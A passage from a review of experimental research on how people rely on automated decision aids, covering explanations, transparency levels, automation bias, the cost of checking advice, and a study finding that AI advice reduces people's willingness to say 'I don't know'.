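But the explanation was the same for every slide, so the students had to work out for themselves where it applied. The explanation also increased their reliance on the detector even when that reliance was unwarranted. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an explanation can prevent a collapse of trust, but much weaker evidence that it helps people judge individual recommendations.

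Later studies of automated driving have a similar limitation. Luo and colleagues describe two studies by Koo and colleagues, from 2014 and 2016, in which drivers heard why the car was braking, such as a hazard ahead. The drivers felt less anxious and more in control, and were more accepting of the system. But these attitudes could improve just as much if the car were braking for no good reason.

### Confidence that changes from case to case

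McGuirl and Sarter tested the value of case-by-case information more directly. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice buildup on the aircraft. The aid used a neural network and was sometimes wrong. Fifteen pilots knew only its overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

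The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The comparison group knew the aid's overall reliability, so the advantage came from information beyond that average.

However, the display showed the aid's level of confidence without the reasons for it, so a pilot could see that confidence was low but not what the aid had failed to take into account. The result supports the claim that people can use information about individual cases, but it does not show whether they can use reasons.

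Other experiments on reliability and confidence figures have had mixed results. Luo and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in which people used an imperfect identification aid to tell friend from foe. When people knew the aid's reliability, their threshold *β* for acting on it came closer to the ideal. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson told people that an aid's hit rate was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". They found no benefit to trust or performance compared with an earlier study in which people had no such information.

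### Which reliability figure people see

Du, Huang and Yang suspected that these studies disagreed because they had shown people different figures. Their *Not All Information Is Equal* (2020) is the threat-detector experiment that Luo and colleagues summarise, in which 60 people also did a manual tracking task. It compared the effects of showing people the overall success rate, the hit rate paired with the *correct-rejection rate* (here the share of safe periods that get an all-clear), and *predictive values* (the share of alarms that are true and the share of all-clears that are true). Hit and correct-rejection rates were the least helpful for both people's performance and their dependence on the detector.

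A hypothetical detector shows how much the figures can differ. It catches 90% of threats and correctly gives the all-clear in 80% of safe periods. The table shows its results over 1,000 periods in two places, one where threats are rare and one where they are common.

| | Threat in 100 periods | Threat in 500 periods |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 450 |
| False alarms | 180 | 100 |
| Correct all-clears | 720 | 400 |
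| Missed threats | 10 | 50 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 80% | 80% |
| Overall success rate | 81% | 85% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 33% | 82% |
| Share of all-clears that are true | 99% | 89% |

The hit rate and correct-rejection rate are the same in both places, yet an alarm in the first place is probably false and an alarm in the second is probably true. To get from one kind of figure to the other, a person has to know how common threats are and apply Bayes' rule:

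share of alarms that are true = *hp* ÷ [*hp* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *p*)]

Here *h* is the hit rate, *k* is the correct-rejection rate and *p* is the share of periods with a threat. Few people will do this calculation in their heads while also tracking a target. Someone who reads "90% of threats detected" as "90% of alarms are true" will respond to far too many alarms when threats are rare.

The overall success rate can be misleading in the same way. In the first column it is 81%, although only a third of the alarms are true. It is a much better guide in the second column, so how much it helps in other settings may depend on how common threats are.

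Predictive values are a small step towards judging each recommendation, since they give one figure for alarms and another for silence. But every alarm gets the same figure, so the person needs information about the case itself to judge one alarm differently from another.

### Three levels of transparency

The low, medium and high transparency conditions in many experiments broadly correspond to the three levels of the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Boyce and colleagues, 2014), published through the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the model. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The model applies these three steps to an operator's knowledge of an automated agent. Level 1 covers the agent's plan, Level 2 adds its reasoning, and Level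 3 adds its projections of what will happen and how uncertain they are.

The task that Gegoff and colleagues used can illustrate the levels. People choose between uninhabited vehicles for a mission. In one mission, travel time counts for 20% of the decision, and the risk of discovery and fuel use count for 40% each.

| Level | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Plan A is the ground vehicle. Plan B is the aerial vehicle. |
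| 2 | The ground vehicle is better on travel time and fuel. The aerial vehicle is less likely to be discovered. |
| 3 | A hazard on the aerial vehicle's path is expected to add 10 minutes to its journey. |

At Level 1 the operator can only accept the plan or work out the answer alone. At Level 2 the operator can see that the ground vehicle is better on factors worth 60% of the decision, and can object if one of the comparisons looks wrong. At Level 3 the operator can also check the aid's forecasts. Here the map shows that the hazard will add 14 minutes, so the aid has made a mistake. An operator who saw only the final travel time would have to redo the calculation to find the mistake.

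Correcting the mistake makes the aerial vehicle even slower, so Plan A remains the better choice. An operator who rejected every recommendation with a flaw in its reasons would therefore reject some good ones. For this reason, Gegoff and colleagues asked people on every mission both whether the plan was right and whether the information was accurate.

Level 3 also covers uncertainty. The display might add, for instance, that the weather report for the aerial vehicle's path is three hours old.

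Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model in a similar task. An agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for missions with several kinds of uninhabited vehicle. Every participant completed eight missions at each level of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

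With each higher level of transparency, people performed better, trusted the agent more, and rated it as more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase, whereas earlier research had found similar benefits but also more work and slower decisions.

The experiment also tested the view under favourable conditions. A person who always followed the first choice would have been right in only 15 of 24 missions, so participants had many errors to catch and a strong reason to look for them. The errors came from a mismatch between the agent's plan and outside information, which is easier to notice when the agent's reasoning is on screen. An aid that is right 95% of the time and fails in ways its reasons don't reveal would be a much harder test.

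*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which displays based on the SAT model improved performance and helped people calibrate their trust. Adding information about the agent's uncertainty did not raise trust further. This is consistent with the view, because a person who learns that an agent is unsure in some cases should trust it less in those cases.

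Later tests of the model only partly confirm the promising early results. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that access to an agent's reasoning discouraged complacency in one experiment and had little effect in another. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people given fuller reasons no longer rejected more good advice from an unreliable aid than from a reliable one, but they still accepted too many of the reliable aid's errors.

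### What the view predicts

If seeing the reasons helps people judge advice, people who see them should accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Both effects should grow with practice, as people learn which parts of the reasons tend to be wrong. The table gives invented results that would fit this view, for a two-option task and an aid that is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Acceptance rate | *d′* | Correct decisions |
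|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 80% | 60% | 76% | 0.59 | 72 |
| Reasons, at first | 90% | 40% | 80% | 1.53 | 84 |
| Reasons, after practice | 95% | 25% | 81% | 2.32 | 91 |

The acceptance rate hardly changes, although the person has become much better at telling good advice from bad. If people instead accepted both right and wrong advice more often, they would be giving in to the aid more readily. Higher trust ratings wouldn't show which of these had happened, and neither would the rise in trust that Luo and colleagues saw over repeated rounds of their treasure-hunting game.

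People need feedback to learn from practice, and Gegoff and colleagues gave it after each of 120 missions. People also have to consider explanations in enough detail before the explanations can help them catch AI errors, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. In their online study, many participants spent little time on the explanations.

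## The view that seeing the reasons makes people accept more advice, right or wrong

People who barely read an explanation, like many in the study by Spillner and colleagues, are unlikely to find a mistake in it, but its presence may still reassure them. Another view is therefore that showing reasons mainly persuades people to accept more advice, whether or not it is right.

A rationale is also an argument for the recommendation. When an aid recommends a ground vehicle because it is faster and uses less fuel, the operator sees two points in the vehicle's favour and has to think of the points against it without help. An aid usually produces reasons in the same way whether its recommendation is right or wrong, so the reasons for a wrong one can be just as detailed and fluent. Reasons may also make the aid seem competent, much as a colleague who explains a bad decision still seems to have thought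 about it.

Signal detection theory makes this idea precise. If reasons make right and wrong recommendations look more convincing by the same amount, both bell curves move up the scale together. The distance between them, *d′*, stays the same, but more of each curve lies above the person's threshold, so the person accepts more advice of both kinds. In the data, this looks the same as a lower threshold, which also makes *c* more negative.

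### Automation bias

This view rests partly on older research on *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an aid's advice over contradictory information from other sources. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, who studied it in the 1990s, distinguished two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by accepting a spell-checker's wrong correction. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, such as a misspelling that the spell-checker didn't underline.

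In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The gauges were always right, but the aid occasionally failed. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

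Professional pilots also make errors of commission. In a simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down. They insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle.

The experiments show that people readily follow wrong advice, but these aids gave no reasons for their advice, so the results don't show that reasons make people follow more of it. A 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt includes evidence for and against the idea that they do. In one study, more detail on the screen made people less cautious about accepting advice. In another, people who knew how the system reasoned adjusted their reliance and showed less bias.

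### Reasons in a convoy task

Wright and colleagues tested whether showing people the reasons for advice leads to more or fewer errors of commission. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles on three half-hour missions through a simulated city. Six times per mission, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. Six of the 18 recommendations were wrong. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from their commander.

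Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the planned route, and messages from the commander confirmed whether the hazards were there. Participants therefore had all the information they needed to choose correctly without RoboLeader. Each experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the reason for it, and the third saw the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour or six.

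Wright and colleagues scored complacent behaviour as the number of wrong recommendations a person accepted, from zero to six. The table gives each group's average, along with the number of right recommendations accepted. The values of *d′* and *c* come from these averages, so they are only a rough guide to how individuals behaved.

| | Right advice accepted (of 12) | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | *d′* | *c* |
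|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | | |
| No reasons | 11.15 (93%) | 3.25 (54%) | 1.37 | −0.79 |
| Reasons | 10.90 (91%) | 1.14 (19%) | 2.21 | −0.23 |
| Reasons and age | 11.25 (94%) | 2.65 (44%) | 1.68 | −0.69 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | |
| No reasons | 8.25 (69%) | 1.00 (17%) | 1.46 | +0.24 |
| Reasons | 8.20 (68%) | 0.90 (15%) | 1.51 | +0.28 |
| Reasons and age | 8.90 (74%) | 1.50 (25%) | 1.32 | +0.01 |

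In the first experiment, people who saw reasons accepted about a third as many wrong recommendations as people who saw none. Their acceptance of right recommendations did not differ significantly. The persuasion view predicts that people who see reasons will accept more of both. The reasons probably helped because people could check them. Someone who knows that a detour is meant to avoid fog can look for a message from the commander that the fog has cleared.

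Seeing the reasons did not make people trust RoboLeader more either. On a scale from 12 to 84, the group that saw reasons alone gave it an average trust rating of 54.4, compared with 58.6 in the group without reasons and 61.6 in the group that also saw the age of the information. Only the difference between the two groups that saw reasons was statistically significant. The group with the lowest trust made the best decisions, which Wright and colleagues took as a sign that its members were judging the advice more critically.

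Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit, and people accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as with reasons alone. More information did lead to more acceptance here, but persuasion is an odd explanation, since a six-hour-old report is a reason to doubt the advice. Wright and colleagues, who hadn't told participants how to use the ages, suggest that the ages were ambiguous and that people deferred to RoboLeader when they were unsure what to make of them.

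In the second experiment, the map showed possible hazards on the detour as well as on the planned route. RoboLeader's reasons now covered every hazard and the weight it gave each. This time the reasons made no significant difference. Even without them, people accepted only one wrong recommendation in six, so there were few errors left to prevent.

That low error rate overstates how well people without reasons judged the advice, because they also rejected more than four times as many right recommendations as their counterparts in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues think that the extra hazards on the map gave people more grounds for rejecting a detour. The figures for the two groups without reasons fit this explanation, since *d′* is almost the same (1.37 and 1.46) while *c* rises from −0.79 to +0.24. The fuller map seems to have made people more reluctant to accept advice without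 making them much better at judging it. Information against a recommendation can apparently shift people's threshold for accepting it, as the persuasion view expects information in its favour to do.

### Explanations from an AI no better than its users

The most influential evidence that showing people the reasons persuades them comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the source of the law-school test data that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. The study tested 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering the law-school questions. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that blindly following it was unlikely to give the best results.

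Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, and for the law-school questions it was a written justification. In every condition, people working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant further improvement. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

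A pilot study with 150 people suggests how this can happen. One beer review opened with praise and ended with criticism. If the AI called it positive and highlighted only the praise, a reader could easily stop there and miss the criticism. Overreliance rose less when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, presumably because people then considered both answers. Bansal and colleagues then tested a display that explained the alternative answer only when the AI was unsure. It did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations, though there were signs that it moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

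The comparison group in this study already saw the AI's confidence, so the results show what explanations add to a confidence figure. Explanations might add more to a recommendation shown alone. Highlighted words are also a limited kind of explanation, because they show which words affected the AI's recommendation but not why those words matter.

More recently, the written explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also did not measurably improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The extra acceptance may do little harm, though, since Guo and colleagues found that it lowered people's performance very little on the law-school questions.

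### Analysts who did not rely more on explained advice

Explanations don't always increase acceptance. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, describes an experiment in which intelligence analysts counted four-door cars in blurry satellite images. An AI appeared to supply a count for each image, but the numbers were random values centred on the right answer. Some analysts saw only this count, while others saw estimates from six models, with a table of statistics for working out which model fitted best.

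Hood measured reliance by how close an analyst's count was to the AI's. Among the 47 analysts who finished, reliance did not differ significantly between the two formats. But those who saw the table were more accurate, with counts off by 3.9 on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. In a second experiment, business analysts and editors counted mistakes in texts. Participants again made fewer errors in their counts with the fuller format, and reliance again did not differ significantly.

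The monograph gives conflicting accounts of how much people said they relied on the advice. According to its key findings, people reported relying more on explained advice but did not actually do so. In the detailed results, they reported relying on it less. Analysts in the car task rated their reliance at 3.72 on average without the table and 3.35 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The second experiment showed a clearer difference in the same direction, but the monograph prints the same two averages for errors and for reported reliance, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. On either account, people's reports did not match their behaviour, as with the pilots who insisted that they would not have shut down the engine.

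The study is a weak test of whether showing reasons makes people accept more advice. A table of model statistics is very different from an argument in words, and an experiment with 47 people could easily miss a modest effect. Hood also had no counts from the analysts before they saw the AI's, so a final count close to the AI's might reflect reliance on it or careful counting.

### When accepting more advice is a gain

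Even if seeing the reasons makes people accept more advice, right or wrong, their decisions may improve. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, people working alone judged about 51% of the reviews correctly, the AI about 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have raised the last group's accuracy by 12 percentage points, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to accept more of it would have helped.

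In a task with two options, the effect of extra acceptance on the share of correct decisions is:

change in accuracy = *r* × rise in acceptance of right advice − (1 − *r*) × rise in acceptance of wrong advice

If the aid's reliability, *r*, is 80% and showing the reasons raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 8 − 2, or 6 points. If *r* is 50%, the same increase in acceptance doesn't improve accuracy.

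But acceptance of right and wrong advice often can't rise equally. Someone who already accepts 95% of right advice has little room to accept more. If seeing the reasons raises that to 97% but also raises acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 80%, accuracy with the same 80% reliable aid falls by 2.4 percentage points. Persuasion therefore helps less, and can do more harm, the more good advice people already accept.

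Bansal and colleagues also object to counting extra acceptance as a success, because if people do best by accepting everything, the AI would be just as accurate deciding alone. Organisations often keep a person in charge because some errors are too serious to leave to a machine, and that person is less likely to catch an error if an explanation makes it more convincing. The formula above also treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, even a small rise in overreliance can outweigh a large drop in the number of right recommendations rejected.

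### Telling persuasion from better judgement

The persuasion view predicts that people who see the reasons will accept more advice, both right and wrong, with little change in *d′*. The table compares this prediction with the previous view's, using invented results for an aid that is right in 80 of 100 two-option cases.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Acceptance rate | *d′* | Correct decisions |
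|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 80% | 60% | 76% | 0.59 | 72 |
| Reasons that persuade | 90% | 75.6% | 87% | 0.59 | 77 |
| Reasons that help people judge | 90% | 40% | 80% | 1.53 | 84 |

In both rows with reasons, people accept right advice equally often, and correct decisions increase. The two rows differ only in how people respond to the aid's errors, so an experimenter who reported only acceptance of right advice and correct decisions could mistake persuasion for better judgement.

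Real explanations may both help people tell right advice from wrong and make them readier to accept advice in general. For example, if reasons raised acceptance of right advice to 95% and left acceptance of wrong advice at 60%, *d′* would rise to 1.39 and *c* would fall from −0.55 to −0.95.

With practice, people might become harder to persuade if they learn from feedback that well-argued advice can be wrong. Without feedback, they would have little reason to become more sceptical, and a long run of plausible explanations could make them less so.

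## The view that people save effort and check advice only when it pays

Showing people the reasons for a recommendation can help them judge it only if they examine those reasons. Another view of dependence is that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort. Checking takes time and attention that they could use for other work, and when an aid has nearly always been right, almost every check ends with the person accepting the advice anyway, so it is reasonable to check less. The person will then accept some of the aid's rare errors, but catching them may not be worth the time and attention it would take.

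### When checking pays

The reasoning comes from research on supervisory monitoring, in which a person oversees an automated system and has to decide what to look at. As Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues explain in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), theories in this field hold that people attend to information when they expect it to be valuable for their task. For a decision aid, this gives a simple rule. Checking a recommendation pays when

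chance of error × chance of catching it × loss from accepting it > cost of checking

Suppose a check catches 70% of errors and takes 5 points' worth of time and attention, and accepting a wrong recommendation loses a person 100 points. The table shows what happens as the other quantities change.

| | Estimated chance of error | Average value of a check | Cost of a check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
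| At first | 10% | 0.10 × 0.7 × 100 = 7 | 5 | Yes |
| After good experience | 5% | 0.05 × 0.7 × 100 = 3.5 | 5 | No |
| With a clearer display | 5% | 0.05 × 0.7 × 100 = 3.5 | 2 | Yes |

If the 5% estimate is correct, a person who checks 100 recommendations without the clearer display loses 650 points on average, 500 from checking and 150 from errors they miss. A person who checks none of them loses only 500 points. But the person who never checks also accepts all of the aid's errors, so a researcher would record an overreliance rate of 100%.

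People can accept more errors from a more reliable aid. When the aid is wrong ten times in 100, the person in the example checks everything and accepts three errors on average. When it is wrong five times in 100, the person checks nothing and accepts all five, although the total loss falls from 800 points to 500. Reasoning like this could explain why people in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues rejected a smaller share of the errors when the aid was highly reliable.

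The rule of checking advice only when the benefit exceeds the effort leaves out some practical problems. Checking can lead someone to reject good advice, which makes checking less useful. Someone who stops checking may also fail to notice that the aid has got worse, unless they learn of the bad outcomes. And the person who does the checking may not be the one who suffers the loss, so a policy that saves a busy doctor effort may be bad for the patients.

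Showing the reasons for advice can also lead people to check more, because checking takes less effort, as in the last row of the table. Or it can reassure them, so that they think an error is less likely and check less.

### Paying to use a calculator

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of an aid that was sometimes wrong. They could check its advice with a calculator, but doing so cost them money. The payment scheme also made some decisions riskier than others, and the study compared a basic display with a more transparent one.

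When the risk was high, people verified more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload. The rule predicts the extra checking, since a check is more valuable when the possible loss is larger.

People with the more transparent display used the calculator less. Their decisions were no more accurate than those of people with the basic display, but unlike that group, they did not spend extra time on high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, because people saved time and checked less without a measured loss of accuracy. The result also fits the effort-saving view. If the display already shows how the aid compared the vehicles, reading it may be an easier way to check the advice than using the calculator.

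Critics of this view can find the same result worrying, because the calculator let people work out the answer independently, whereas the display showed them the aid's own reasoning. People seem to have used the fuller display to save effort rather than to make better decisions. The display may also have reassured people who never examined it closely. People would use the calculator less whether they had found an easier way to check or had stopped checking, so this result can't distinguish between the two.

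A later experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues raises doubts about how closely people follow the rule. In a similar task, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then chose between a basic display and a fuller one that showed the aid's reasons. They chose the fuller display on only 39% of missions, even though it appeared without delay and added little clutter. They chose it mainly for missions that looked hard, which they had rated 5.5 out of ten on average, compared with 3.9 for the others.

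Risk made almost no difference. The students chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were no better at rejecting wrong advice when the risk was high. Tatasciore and colleagues think it unlikely that the students cared too little about the money, because they had used the same kind of payment scheme as Loft and colleagues. The students seem to have considered how much help they needed but not how much an error would cost.

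Habit may also play a part. Across this experiment and a second one with 88 students, 33 people never opened the fuller display and 16 opened it every time. Letting people choose whether to see the reasons did not make their decisions more accurate than showing everyone the same display, although the researchers had hoped that those who chose to see the reasons would study them more carefully.

### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

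If people check advice less when checking takes more effort, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. They could accept the suggestion, check it, or ignore it and solve the maze themselves.

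For some participants, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. These participants could therefore check the suggestion by following the path, which is much quicker in a large maze than searching for the exit.

The highlighted path made no measurable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could solve easily without it. It also made no clear difference in 25 by 25 mazes, where the researchers had expected a benefit. But in 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

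Other participants got the same path as a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. This is also evidence against the persuasion view, since the written steps did not increase overreliance either.

The average overreliance rate was zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people used this version. In another study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. People also put a higher monetary value on help from explanations when the explanations were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

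The results support the effort-saving view, but a maze is an unusually favourable test of it. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that went through a wall, which proved that the AI had made a mistake. Few explanations outside a laboratory expose errors so clearly. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading and judging a written argument for a test answer takes about as much effort as answering the question. They suggest that this is why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies, such as the one by Bansal and colleagues.

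Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested a more realistic case with 208 people who checked factual claims. A language-model-based AI system gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click, and then had to decide whether to use it or do more research.

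People used the documents less when they had a written explanation, much as people in the experiment by Loft and colleagues used the calculator less. But they turned to the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Those who said they trusted the system less also tended to rely more on the documents, as one would expect if they thought an error more likely. People seem to have used the explanation partly to decide whether a further check was worthwhile, which works well as long as the explanations for bad advice look inadequate or flawed.

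### Making people think first

A designer can make advice harder to accept without thinking, instead of making it easier to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Some people had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

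The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of meals. In the others it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI with ordinary explanations | AI with forcing |
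|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not make people more accurate overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people using these designs also relied less on the AI when it was right, which would offset the gain. The designs were unpopular, and people found them more complex. People who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

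The benefits of forcing also depended on how much people enjoyed mental effort. With forcing, participants who said they enjoyed it found the best complete replacement for 11% of the meals where the AI was wrong, compared with 2% without forcing. For those who enjoyed it less, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the effort-saving view if some people find thinking more burdensome than others do.

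Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as reducing the time and effort people save by accepting advice blindly. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves no time by doing so, and someone who has already made a decision has already done much of the thinking. Yet with forcing, people made the right choice only 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so people who answered first apparently did no better than the others, and some must have given up right answers they had already worked out.

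The wish to save effort can't easily explain that, but trust in a better adviser can. People were right 42% of the time on their own and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone unsure of their answer had good reason to switch to the AI's.

The later experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues partly test letting people ask for help, because their students always saw the recommendation and chose only whether to see the reasons for it. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict that of Buçinca and colleagues, but it suggests that giving people a button to ask for help won't by itself make them think harder.

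### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

In the studies described so far, people had to choose between an aid's answer and another answer, but in practice they can often decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Stronger models often answered the same questions correctly, so the experiments show how people respond to bad advice, not how common it is.

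In the first experiment, 314 people either answered alone or could ask the model for help on each question. Those who answered alone said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using saved answers from the model. This time the shares were 44% and 3%.

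In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for declining. In Study 2, people also rated their confidence after every question. Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings and reminded people of the payments each time. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so people no longer had to ask for it.

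| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

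The largest drop in "I don't know" answers across the five experiments was from 44% to 3%, but these answers nearly disappeared in all five. Study 2 started with a lower share, possibly because the confidence ratings encouraged people to guess.

People also gave fewer correct answers with the AI, so they must have replaced some answers they would have got right. In Study 4, many people probably copied what they saw. One of the 18 saved answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied every answer would therefore be correct about 6% of the time, close to the 7% that people actually got right when no money was at stake.

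Putting money at stake reduced some of the harm. People asked the AI for help less often (in Study 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3), and in all three experiments those with access to the AI gave more correct answers. In Studies 3 and 4, they also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase "I don't know" answers less among people with the AI, but they found no clear sign of this. The increase was similar in both groups, so the gap between them barely changed.

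### What saved effort leaves unexplained

Saving effort doesn't easily explain the remaining gap, because a person who doesn't want to check the AI's answer can say "I don't know" just as easily as copy it. In Study 4, people didn't have to ask for advice, so the convenience of asking can't explain why they followed it.

The payments did not favour answering either. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 3, people with the AI and money at stake answered 92% of the questions but got only 16% of all the questions right. At those rates, a typical person would lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

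A defender of the effort-saving view can reply that the participants followed the AI because they believed it. In Study 2, average confidence with money at stake was 38 out of 100 without the AI and 74 with it. Someone who really had a 74% chance of being right would gain about 5 cents per answer on average. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that at the start, and many had probably received useful answers from chatbots before. The researchers have not tested whether people decline as rarely when the AI is usually right.

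This reply defends the calculation but doesn't explain the false confidence. It also fits poorly with what people did when money was at stake. If they had simply believed the AI was right about three times in four, the chance to earn money should have made them ask for its help more often. Instead they asked less often, which suggests they had doubts about the AI. They may have given those doubts more weight when an error would cost them money, but even then they rarely declined to answer.

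Marcoccia and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People may trust the AI, they may feel that answering takes less effort once an answer is available, or a fluent answer may suppress the feeling of uncertainty that would normally make them pause. If fluency has that effect, the rule for when to check is incomplete, because the advice changes a person's estimate of whether it needs checking. Larger payments might still close more of the gap, because people could earn at most 60 cents from correct answers. The researchers also did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer looked for a better one elsewhere.

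## The view that people use good aids too little

In many experiments, people reject more than a few of a very good aid's answers, even though accepting an answer usually takes less effort than working one out. This suggests that saving effort isn't their main aim. The view that people use good aids too little starts from this finding. Its proponents agree that people depend more on better aids, but argue that dependence rises less than the improvement warrants, so people lose more by ignoring good advice as aids improve.

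Suppose a task has two options and a person can't tell right advice from wrong. The aid is right in 60 cases out of 100, and the person rejects 40 recommendations at random. On average, 24 of those are right and 16 are wrong, so the person makes eight fewer correct decisions than by accepting everything. Then the aid improves to 90 right in 100, and the person rejects only 20 recommendations, again at random. On average, 18 of those are right and two are wrong, so the person makes 16 fewer correct decisions than by accepting everything. The person now depends on the aid more but loses twice as many correct decisions by overruling it.

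### Judging dots with a 93% reliable aid

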